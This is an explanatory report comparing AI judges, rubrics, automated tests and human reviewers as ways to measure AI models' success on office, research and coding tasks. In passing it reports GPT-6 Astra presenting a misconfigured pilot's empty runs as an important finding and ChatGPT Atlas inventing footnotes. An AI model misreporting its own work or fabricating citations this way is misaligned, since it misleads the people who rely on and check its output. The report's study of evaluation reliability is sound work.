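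The AI grader's 66% agreement with professionals and the professionals' 71% agreement with each other also reflect different kinds of disagreement. If we pick two professionals at random from the same pool, neither is more likely than the other to favour the models, so their differences tend to cancel over 1,980 comparisons. A single AI grader can make the same mistake throughout, and more comparisons won't remove it. So an AI grader could agree with professionals 71% of the time and still report a badly wrong win rate.

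The gap in accuracy may also be wider than the five-point gap in agreement. If one deliverable in each pair really is better, every professional identifies it with the same probability *q*, and graders err independently, then two professionals agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This equals 70.8% when *q* is about 82%. An AI grader that identifies the better deliverable with probability *r* agrees with a professional with probability *r*·*q* + (1 − *r*)·(1 − *q*), which equals 65.7% when *r* is about 74%. Under these assumptions, a professional picks the wrong deliverable 18% of the time and the AI grader 26% of the time. Real comparisons include ties and vary in difficulty, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, a grader could exceed 71% agreement, since a perfect one would agree with a single professional about 82% of the time.

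### When professionals disagree

That calculation assumes that one deliverable is really better, which is often doubtful for office documents. GDPval's graders considered structure, style, format, appearance and relevance as well as correctness. One manager may reasonably want a two-page memo where another wants the full analysis. A "true" win rate is an average of such opinions, so it would change with a different pool of professionals.

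Other faults are factual, such as a spreadsheet total that doesn't add up. An AI grader that disagrees with professionals about layout is much less worrying than one that misses wrong totals, but both kinds of disagreement lower the agreement rate by the same amount. To tell the two apart, someone would have to read the written justifications that GDPval's professionals gave and count how often the AI grader had missed a factual fault.

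Agreement also depends on what graders are asked. The people who graded the Remote Labor Index agreed with each other much less often when comparing two AI deliverables than when deciding whether a client would accept one. By GDPval's formula, their agreement on comparisons would be about 75%, close to the 71% agreement among OpenAI's professionals. Even careful graders seem to disagree this often when making comparisons.

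### GDPval-AA: a rating without a success rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the 220 public tasks without professional graders. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes a version in which two models did the same task and Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged the result a win, a loss or a tie. The current version uses a panel of judges and, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, hides which model made each deliverable.

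The results feed into an Elo rating, the system best known from chess. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the formula predicts that it will win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

GPT-5.2 led the earlier version with 1428 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 1399. A 29-point lead means the judge should prefer GPT-5.2's work about 54% of the time.

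The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would leave them unchanged. Artificial Analysis therefore has to fix the scale by hand, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. OpenAI's original comparison used a professional's deliverable as the reference point. Artificial Analysis uses another model's deliverable instead, so its ratings don't show how close a model's work is to a professional's.

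Leniency in the usual sense cannot affect such a rating, because the judge never decides whether a deliverable is good enough. A preference for polish or for the judge's own family of models can still affect it. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that model rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy where correct answers existed to check against. Most office documents have no answer key, so the finding may not carry over to work where faults are harder to spot.

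### APEX-Agents: checking facts against a rubric

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor, has 480 tasks from corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. An AI judge checks the agent's output against a rubric of facts it should contain. According to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Fable 5 passed 40.9% of the law tasks, 46.4% of the consulting tasks and 47.7% of the banking tasks on a single attempt. Across four runs, it solved 246 of the 480 tasks, or 51%.

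The share of solved tasks rose only slightly from one run to four, which is weak evidence against frequent random errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly passed 10% of bad work at random, a task that the model never solved would have a 34% chance of passing at least once in four runs, and the share would have risen much more. The small rise doesn't rule out consistent errors, because a judge that made the same mistake on every run wouldn't cause the share to rise.

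A pass also means only that the document met the rubric's criteria, so a legal memo can pass and still give poor advice or contain a false statement that the rubric's writer didn't foresee. How reliably judges mark each criterion on long documents is a separate question.

### AA-Briefcase: three marks for the same deliverable

Artificial Analysis' own office benchmark, AA-Briefcase, combines a rubric with comparisons. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated multi-week projects in fields such as banking operations and product management. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 source files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the documents contradict each other, as they would in a real company.

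AI judges check each deliverable against a rubric of pass/fail criteria and compare its analysis and presentation with those of another model's deliverable. Artificial Analysis keeps these three assessments separate to expose work that looks polished but is wrong or poorly reasoned.

At the launch in June 2026, Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analysis, but Opus 4.8 shared the lead on presentation. Both models often viewed images of their finished pages before submitting them. Fable 5 did so 21 times per task and Opus 4.8 did so 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview almost never did. This helps a model catch overlapping text, but it doesn't reveal that a figure came from the wrong email.

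Fable 5 also had the highest combined Elo rating, but it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria. Elo ratings only compare models with each other, so they don't show how rarely even the top-rated model completed a task in full. Requiring every criterion to be met is probably a strict test of success, since a client might forgive one missed criterion out of many.

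The rubric judge could inflate even this figure because it receives the task, the criterion and the deliverable, but never the source files. Its instructions are to check that citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", without confirming what the source contains. A report could therefore cite a real email for a claim that the email doesn't support and still pass a criterion about citations. The judge can still catch a wrong figure when the criterion gives the correct one. GDPval's professionals had the reference files and could check any claim they doubted.

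Artificial Analysis tries to limit favouritism with panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each rubric criterion is assigned to one judge, which alone grades it for every model. This treats all the graded models alike and keeps any one company's judge from deciding every verdict, but no second judge corrects mistakes. If a judge misreads a criterion, it may misread it for every model.

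The comparison scores also depend on an assumption about the judges' accuracy. Since version 1.1, Artificial Analysis has fitted the ratings with a statistical model called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges that sometimes pick the weaker deliverable. If a perfect judge would prefer the first deliverable with probability *p*, and the actual judge follows that preference with probability *η*, the chance that it picks the first deliverable is

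*η*·*p* + (1 − *η*)·(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 75% and *η* is 0.8, the judge picks the stronger model's work only 65% of the time. Without correction, that rate implies a lead of about 108 Elo points. Correcting for the judge's errors raises the lead to about 191. Artificial Analysis reports that the change shifted scores but largely preserved the order of models. It estimates *η* from earlier judgments in the same benchmark, not from human verdicts, so the correction accounts for inconsistent judges but not for a preference that all of them share.

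### Epoch AI's own work as the test

In November 2026, six models fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard on tasks from Epoch's own work. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which according to Hong are the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of general capabilities.

In the previous month's round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

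*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how AI models' work scored against a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee. The two highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But if a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. The summary doesn't identify who marked the individual criteria. Both results could be correct, because a deliverable can meet most of its criteria and still be unusable.

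One of the faults would be easy for a grader to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader that read only the write-up would see a clear result supported by data. To find the mistake, it would have to check the settings to see why the answers were missing.

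In an earlier trial, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his own tasks in February and judged for himself whether he would use the results. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model, and the page worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine at first, but after two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, Ho would still have preferred to start again. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article onto a publishing site and invented the footnotes. Ho knew what the correct results looked like because he or his colleagues had already done the work.

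GPT-5.2 had by then reached parity with professionals on GDPval. GDPval's main results come from human graders, so a lenient AI judge is not the obvious explanation for the contrast. The tasks differ more, because GDPval's requests contain the full context and exclude work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to colleagues. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse. The standards also differ, since a model can beat one professional's deliverable without producing something an employer can use unchanged.

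Epoch's results cover only 11 tasks from one organisation. A model that fails all of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 24% on similar tasks (the 95% upper confidence limit). Epoch also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing it, however much of the original job they have taken over.

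## Research reports: marking long texts against a rubric

Epoch AI's trial showed that work can meet most of a rubric's criteria and still be unusable. Even so, rubrics are common when work is too complex for a single verdict. Experts write the criteria, and an AI judge marks the work against each one. Benchmarks such as APEX-Agents use this method, and it is the usual way to grade research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations.

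The judge can mark criteria one at a time or all at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the halo effect as a reason to mark them separately. Human raters who have a good impression of one quality give higher marks for others, and AI judges show related effects. Important criteria usually carry more weight in the total score.

### What a judge can check from the text alone

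Suppose an agent writes this (invented) report for a factory:

> Replacing the two cooling pumps would cut their electricity use from 410 to 320 MWh a year [1]. At $0.15 per kWh, this saves $13,500 a year and repays the $54,000 cost in three years. The new pumps can handle water at up to 90 °C [2]. We recommend replacing them.

Source 1 is the factory's meter records and source 2 is the manufacturer's data sheet, which gives a limit of 60 °C. The factory's water reaches 75 °C, so the new pumps would fail.

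| Criterion | What the judge needs | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends for or against replacement | The report | Met |
| Gives a payback period | The report | Met |
| Cites a source for the temperature limit | The report | Met |
| Payback period follows from the figures | The report and a calculation | Not met (54,000 ÷ 13,500 = 4 years) |
| Current electricity use matches the meter records | Source 1 | Met |
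| Source 2 supports the temperature limit | Source 2 | Not met |

A judge that only reads the report can mark the first three criteria correctly, and the report earns full marks on them. Finding the faults that matter to the factory requires redoing the division or opening the data sheet.

If a criterion contains the answer, such as "States a payback period of about four years", the judge doesn't have to calculate it, but this works only for facts the rubric's writer expected. A research agent chooses its own sources, and nobody can write a criterion for every claim it might cite them to support.

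### RuVerBench: how accurately judges mark single criteria

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how well judges do the basic step of checking an output against one criterion. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 instances, each consisting of an AI model's output, one criterion, and a human label for whether the output meets it. Of these, 1,615 use research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 5,000 words. The other 843 come from agentic coding, where the judge reads a record of everything the agent wrote and did, averaging 49,400 tokens.

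Two groups of people independently labelled every instance. They agreed on 90.4% of the instances (κ = 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the met criteria that the judge marks as met, and the unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. In the notation used for whole deliverables, this is (*s* + 1 − *f*)/2, with *s* and *f* now counting criteria. Random guessing scores 50%. Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges, including these:

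| Judge | Research reports | Agentic coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best AI judges were about as accurate as people. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the final labels came from their own verdicts. On research reports, most AI judges did best on criteria about format and worse on those about logic and facts.

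Some judges were too lenient and accepted partial evidence, while others were too strict and added their own requirements. One criterion required all the information in a report to come from 2019 to 2023. Gemini marked it as met based on the report's stated date range, though some of the evidence was older. Opus 4.7 failed an answer that correctly described a software filter because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

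A judge could be lenient on one kind of work and strict on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding but lenient on research reports, and Opus 4.7 was the reverse. Gemini was lenient on both. On average, the three judges' sets of errors overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding.

Strictness matters more on coding, because the agents there had met 83% of the criteria. If GPT-5.4's errors were evenly balanced (*s* = 0.894 and *f* = 0.106), it would score them at only 76%. Gemini couldn't overstate their success by much, since it would score them at 87% even if all its errors were wrong passes. A lenient judge could overstate success more on the research reports, where only 39% of the criteria were met.

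These accuracy figures cover only what a judge can check by reading. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on missing outside information and told annotators not to open links. For the pump report, such a test could include the criterion "cites a source for the temperature limit", but it could include "source 2 supports the temperature limit" only if the record contained the data sheet.

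### REFLECT: faults that the judge has to find

Checking work against a stated criterion is easier than noticing an unexpected fault. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested the harder task by planting faults in research agents' work. For each fault, they chose a passage, checked that the fault was not already there, and had a language model introduce it with a small, plausible change. Two annotators then confirmed that each altered version contained the intended fault and no other major one.

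The resulting benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs of original and altered work. In 140 pairs, the fault is in the agent's reasoning, such as repeating the same search without learning from it. In 132, it is in the agent's use of tools, such as searching with the wrong date or making a claim that the retrieved source does not support. In the other 200, it is in the final report, which may leave part of the question unanswered, go off topic, contradict itself, or contain invented facts or wrong citations.

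Each judge scored the original and the altered version separately, usually by rating several qualities from 1 to 5. The judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher average score, so a tie counted as a miss.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
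| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

Some faults in the study were much easier to catch than others. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool, but only about a third of the report faults that involved invented facts, wrong citations or missing evidence. The best judge caught about half of those.

These percentages can't be read like scores on a test where guessing earns 50%, because ties count as misses. A judge that gave every piece of work the same mark would score zero. Some planted faults were also trivial. In one pair, the only change was from "admits" to "admit", and a grader could reasonably give both versions the same marks.

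Other changes were just as small but serious. One replaced selenate with selenite, a different selenium compound, in a claim about fertilising crops. Another swapped two citation numbers, so that each claim pointed to the wrong source. The altered sentences read as well as the originals, so a judge would need to know the chemistry or the sources to see the problem.

GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored above 91% on research reports in RuVerBench, but none scored above 38% on final reports in REFLECT. The two benchmarks use different measures and set different tasks. In RuVerBench, the criterion specified what to look for, whereas judges in REFLECT had to find the fault themselves and consider it serious enough to lower a mark.

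Judges did better when they scored a short passage instead of the full report. GPT-5.4's success rate on report faults rose from 38% to 55%, and Gemini's from 33% to 57%. Some of this gain probably came from showing the judge the altered passage directly. Faults that depend on the whole text, such as gradual drift from the topic, were easier to see in the full report.

Unaltered reports contain similar faults. *Time to REFLECT* describes a report that put Adobe Premiere Pro's market share at about 35%, citing market overviews and software reviews that did not clearly support the number.

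### ProfBench: criteria that need professional knowledge

Some criteria are hard to mark even when the judge has the right text, because it must recognise a technical point in unfamiliar wording. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each with about 15 to 60 criteria. One finance task asks for an investment memo about IFFIm, a fund that raises money for vaccines. One criterion for this task is that the memo "States that a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could negatively impact IFFIm's rating profile."

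Such a criterion already contains much of the expertise, so the judge only has to decide whether the memo makes this point and doesn't need to know which risks the fund faces. The researchers therefore gave judges neither the original task nor a search tool.

The professionals marked answers from three models, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1. On a sample of 1,127 marks, people with the same expertise agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.91). AI judges agreed with them much less, as measured by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies met and unmet criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, with 79 out of 100. Scores varied widely by field. GPT-5 reached 90 in physics, but no judge exceeded about 70 in chemistry.

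Compared with the professionals' marks, GPT-4.1 overstated the share of criteria met by about 5 percentage points for all three models. Claude Sonnet 4 understated it by 5 to 10 points when it answered without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro got many individual marks wrong, but most of its wrong passes and wrong rejections cancelled out, so it overstated the share by only 2 to 3 points.

GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that Wang, Jung and colleagues chose, came within 1.3 points of the human score for each of the three models. But the researchers had compared dozens of judges on answers from these same models, so the match may not hold for newer models, as the Center for AI Safety found with its own judge.

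Better reports seem to be harder to mark. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the marks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave three research systems on 931 criteria. The judges agreed 78.5% of the time (κ = 0.53). They agreed most on the weakest system (κ = 0.65) and least on the strongest (κ = 0.40). κ fell to 0.31 on the strongest system's most important criteria.

### Does splitting the judgement help?

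*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the US policy research organisation RAND, found that judges usually came closest to experts' scores when they read a single rubric and gave a single score. This seems to be evidence against using long lists of criteria.

The researchers used four sets of work that experts had already scored: school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to specialised biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. In the alternative method for the essays and harmful requests, a model split the rubric into smaller criteria with adjustable weights. For the biology answers and DNA orders, the judge marked each required item in a separate call. The table shows how far the judge's scores were from the experts' on average, as a percentage of the scale, for a large and a small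 model.

| Work | GPT-4.1, one score | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, one score | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| Harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 15.5 |
| DNA orders | 3.8 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

Splitting hurt most on the harmful requests. It made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 on the essays, and it helped Haiku greatly on the biology answers. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. They tested no reasoning models, and all five judges are now old.

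The researchers' finding is only about how a judge should apply criteria. On the biology questions, the judge saw the experts' list of 1 to 22 required items in both conditions. For the essays and harmful requests, a model generated the split criteria, and the researchers tuned the weights on synthetic examples, which they suspect did not resemble the real work closely enough.

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) compared criteria written by a model with criteria written by experienced engineers. Three AI judges marked 92 attempts by coding agents to turn a design into a working website. The judges' average agreement was κ = 0.46 with the model's criteria and 0.60 with the engineers' criteria, which were based on events a judge could observe, such as whether the agent had created one file before another. This supports using explicit expert criteria, but the study measured only agreement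 among AI judges. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric can increase such agreement without bringing the judges' marks closer to people's.

REFLECT offers more direct evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12.5% of the planted faults when it gave a full report one overall score, and 32.5% when it scored several named qualities separately. GPT-5.4 improved from 32% to 38%. The measure may exaggerate this benefit, because an average of several scores can take more values than a single score and so produces fewer ties. Separate scores sometimes made weaker judges worse at assessing the agents' reasoning.

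A judge can also split the answer rather than the rubric. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that broke an answer into separate claims with judges that applied a rubric to the whole answer. On one dataset, all four judges were 7 to 16 points more accurate with the whole answer. On another the advantage was smaller, and on a third, splitting was at least as good. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, offers the explanation that a judge looking at fragments may miss what the answer as a whole leaves out.

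Most of these findings are compatible because the studies changed different things. RAND and RuVerBench come closest to conflicting. In RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues found that every judge they tried on coding became less accurate when it marked four or five criteria in one call, often by more than 10 points. In RAND's study, GPT-4.1 did better when it marked all the items at once. But RAND measured the error in the total score, where a wrong pass and a wrong rejection cancel out, while RuVerBench counted every wrong mark. A single call may therefore be good enough for a total score but a poor way to find out which criteria a report failed.

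### Correct marks and a wrong success rate

A rubric can overstate success even if the judge marks every criterion correctly. Suppose the factory's rubric uses ProfBench's weights, which are 4 points for a critical criterion, 3 for a major one, 2 for a minor one and 1 for an additional one. It has two critical criteria (the right payback period and pumps that can handle the water temperature), four major, three minor and four additional ones, worth 30 points in total. A report that meets every criterion except the one on temperature earns 26 points, or 87%, even though the pumps it recommends would break.

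Now suppose agents write 100 such reports, and the judge marks every criterion correctly:

| Reports | Number | Rubric score | Acceptable to the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet every criterion and have no other serious fault | 12 | 100% | Yes |
| Meet every criterion, but the pumps don't fit the pipes | 8 | 100% | No |
| Fail one critical criterion | 50 | 87% | No |
| Fail both critical criteria | 30 | 73% | No |

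The average score is 85%. With a cut-off of 80%, 70 of the 100 reports pass, but only 12 are acceptable. Although every mark the judge gave was correct, it passed 58 of the 88 unacceptable reports, a false acceptance rate of 66%.

Most of this overstatement comes from averaging, and some benchmarks prevent it by making certain criteria mandatory. In *KWBench* (2026), a task scores zero if it fails any mandatory criterion. The reasoning is that good writing doesn't make up for the wrong discount rate in a financial model, and neat formatting doesn't make up for missing the liability clause in a contract review. *DeliverBench* (2026) also checks for fatal faults separately from the weighted criteria. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives zero for some failures and caps the score for others, for example at 60%.

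If both critical criteria were mandatory, only 20 of the 100 pump reports would pass. The weights would then matter much less, which is useful because rubric writers can get them badly wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of a faulty rubric for a decision memo, with 5 points for the correct filename and 1 for the correct recommendation.

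Mandatory criteria can lead a judge that makes mistakes to understate success. Suppose a rubric has ten of them and the judge marks each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A report that meets all ten would pass only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one that fails a single criterion would pass about 3% of the time. If every bad report failed just one criterion, the judge would understate any true success rate above about 7%. Similar errors might partly explain why Fable 5 so rarely met every criterion on AA-Briefcase.

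Partial credit is also better for comparing weak models. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, four models earned full credit on only 1% to 4% of their runs, so a pass/fail score would hardly separate them. The weighted score shows which came closer to full credit, but it is not a success rate.

Neither gates nor better weights would catch the eight reports that recommend pumps that don't fit, because no criterion mentions the pipes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same gap in rubrics that developers use to train models. An answer loses no points for recommending a needless high-risk medical test if no criterion forbids it. The paper proposes adding a "failure clause" to each part of the rubric, naming a fault that the rest of the answer cannot make up for. Someone still has to think of that fault beforehand, whereas the people who graded the Remote Labor Index could reject a deliverable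 for any fault that would matter to a client.

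## Software: tests, AI judges and the people who must accept the code

Programmers can grade code with automated tests, which most other deliverables lack. These short programs run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. Tests are easy to repeat and don't depend on anyone's opinion, but like a rubric, they cover only what their writer thought of. Code for a real project must also satisfy its maintainers, the people who run the project and decide which changes to accept. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and the maintainers either merge it into the project or ask for revisions.

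### Code that passes its tests but fails review

In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a US nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, compared tests with human review. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken developers on two large open-source projects between 20 minutes and four hours each. The agent could not see the developers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged that maintainers could not merge any of them as written.

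Only 4 of those 15 changes had passed the tests, so the study says little about how often tests pass bad code. With none of four acceptable, the acceptable share could still be as high as 53% (the 95% upper confidence limit). The faults are more informative:

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
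| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for faults in the main function, each kind of fault was about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. The tests checked whether the code worked, but the maintainers would also have to read it, document it and keep it working for years. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four changes that passed. The average task had taken a maintainer 1.3 hours, so even a change that couldn't be merged as written might save time.

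In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, a model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and succeeds only if its change passes all the hidden tests.

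METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, down from 35 points.

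In METR's data, each of the five models attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 changes passed the tests.

| Grader | Success rate | Implied false acceptance rate of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 56% | – |
| Maintainers, adjusted | about 32% | about 35% |
| Maintainers, unadjusted | about 21% | about 44% |

The tests therefore overstated success by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7. No AI judge was involved. Some rejected changes had only stylistic problems, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the problem. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient. But the models had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

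The adjusted figure is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human-written changes. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the models' adjusted success rate between about 26% and 39%. The 68% also shows that a single human verdict can be a poor standard. An AI judge that accepted 70% of the human-written changes would have matched the projects' original decisions slightly better than METR's maintainers did. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) criticises software studies that compare an AI judge with one pooled human label. It recommends comparing the judge with an individual person, separately for work on which people agree and work on which they don't.

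Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change. A test that requires the exact wording of an error message, for example, will reject a working fix that words the message differently. To look for such cases, METR had maintainers review 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found valid changes for only one issue, so wrong passes were probably much more common than wrong rejections in this sample.

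The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter publications, includes no later study of merge decisions up to 16 November 2026. Maintainer acceptance seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available when released. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that recent models speed developers up, whereas early 2025 models slowed experienced developers down.

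### Wrong feedback that every judge approved

An AI judge could in principle detect problems that tests miss, such as unreadable code or a misleading explanation. But in a study by Jain and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, most of the 14 AI judges approved over three quarters of the invalid feedback on students' programs, even when given test results.

The 366 faulty programs came from 69 high-school Python assignments. A model corrected each program and commented on particular lines. Human graders marked a comment invalid if its suggestion was wrong or it referred to code that wasn't there. The judges read the assignment, the student's program, the corrected version, the comments and the test results, and had to list the student's mistakes before giving a verdict. Their instructions presented the comments as a teaching assistant's work, which may have encouraged agreement,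 but also warned that the comments might be invalid.

The judges often missed the same faults. All 14 approved more than a quarter of the invalid comments, and they unanimously rejected only 2%. Combining their votes could therefore help only with the rest. Jain and colleagues compared several methods by the largest error each made in estimating a model's success rate, here the share of its comments that were valid:

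| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Reject if at least 4 of 14 judges object | 2.8 points |
| Regression using human grades for five models | 1.2 points |

The majority vote did badly at first because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. Letting four judges veto a comment worked better but still passed 69% of the invalid comments. The success rates were accurate because few comments were invalid, but the veto is a poor way to decide whether to trust a particular comment.

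The regression applies the formula *p* = *s*·θ + *f*·(1 − θ) to every pairing of a judge with a graded model. The 14 judges and 14 models give 196 observed pass rates, which are used to estimate 42 unknowns, namely each model's true success rate θ and each judge's *s* and *f*. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed rates while staying close to the available human grades. Without any human grades, the largest error was 15.8 points. With grades for one model, the method matched the veto, and with grades for five, the error fell to 1.2 points. The method would give wrong estimates for a judge whose error rates change from model to model, as those of the Center for AI Safety's judge did.

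### Larger judges level off on hard tasks

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges of different strengths, from a model with 20 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, on 3,808 tasks in which an agent must call software tools in the right order. For example, an agent might have to find a customer's contract, read its end date and then send a reminder. The judges marked whether the agent chose the right tools, supplied the right kinds of input, ordered the steps correctly and covered the whole request. The study measured how closely their marks matched those of a script that had the correct sequence and marked the same four things.

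On hard tasks, where the request was vaguer, judges without the correct sequence reached only 77% to 82% agreement for most of the models they graded. Averaged over all five models, agreement ranged from 78% for the weakest judge to 80% for the strongest. Average agreement varied much more by graded model, from 71% for SmolLM3-3B to 84% for Llama 3.3 70B.

The judges were instructed to give full marks by default, which may explain part of this pattern. If the work deserved 80% on average, a judge that gave everything full marks would agree with the script 80% of the time, so its agreement would depend entirely on how well the graded model did. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest models but by at most 1 point for the other three. They conclude that for capable models, the plateau is mainly due to the difficulty of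 the tasks.

Extra reasoning changed one judge's agreement with the script by at most 0.3 points. Showing judges the correct sequence helped some of them but lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suspect that these two relied too much on the reference. But on medium and hard tasks for one model, Gemini agreed with the script as well with a reference from an unrelated task as with the correct one, so it may simply have marked more strictly whenever it saw a reference. The script is also imperfect, since it agreed with a human annotator on 92.7% of marks in a check of 120 hard tasks.

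### Judges that use the website

A judge that only reads code may not notice that a button does nothing. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested in *WebDevJudge* whether operating the software helps. They collected 654 pairs of websites and web apps, each pair built by two models for the same request. Experts chose the better one in each pair or declared a tie. Human graders agreed with these verdicts 84.6% of the time. The best AI judge, GPT-4.1, agreed 70.3% of the time when it compared the two sites' code and screenshots directly.

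The judge that operated the sites agreed with the experts only 60.6% of the time, but it graded each site separately, which is harder. Among judges that also graded one site at a time, but from code and a screenshot, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 60.9% of the time and the best judge 63.9%. GPT-4.1 reached 65.0% with rubrics like those followed by the judge that operated the sites, so operating them gave no advantage.

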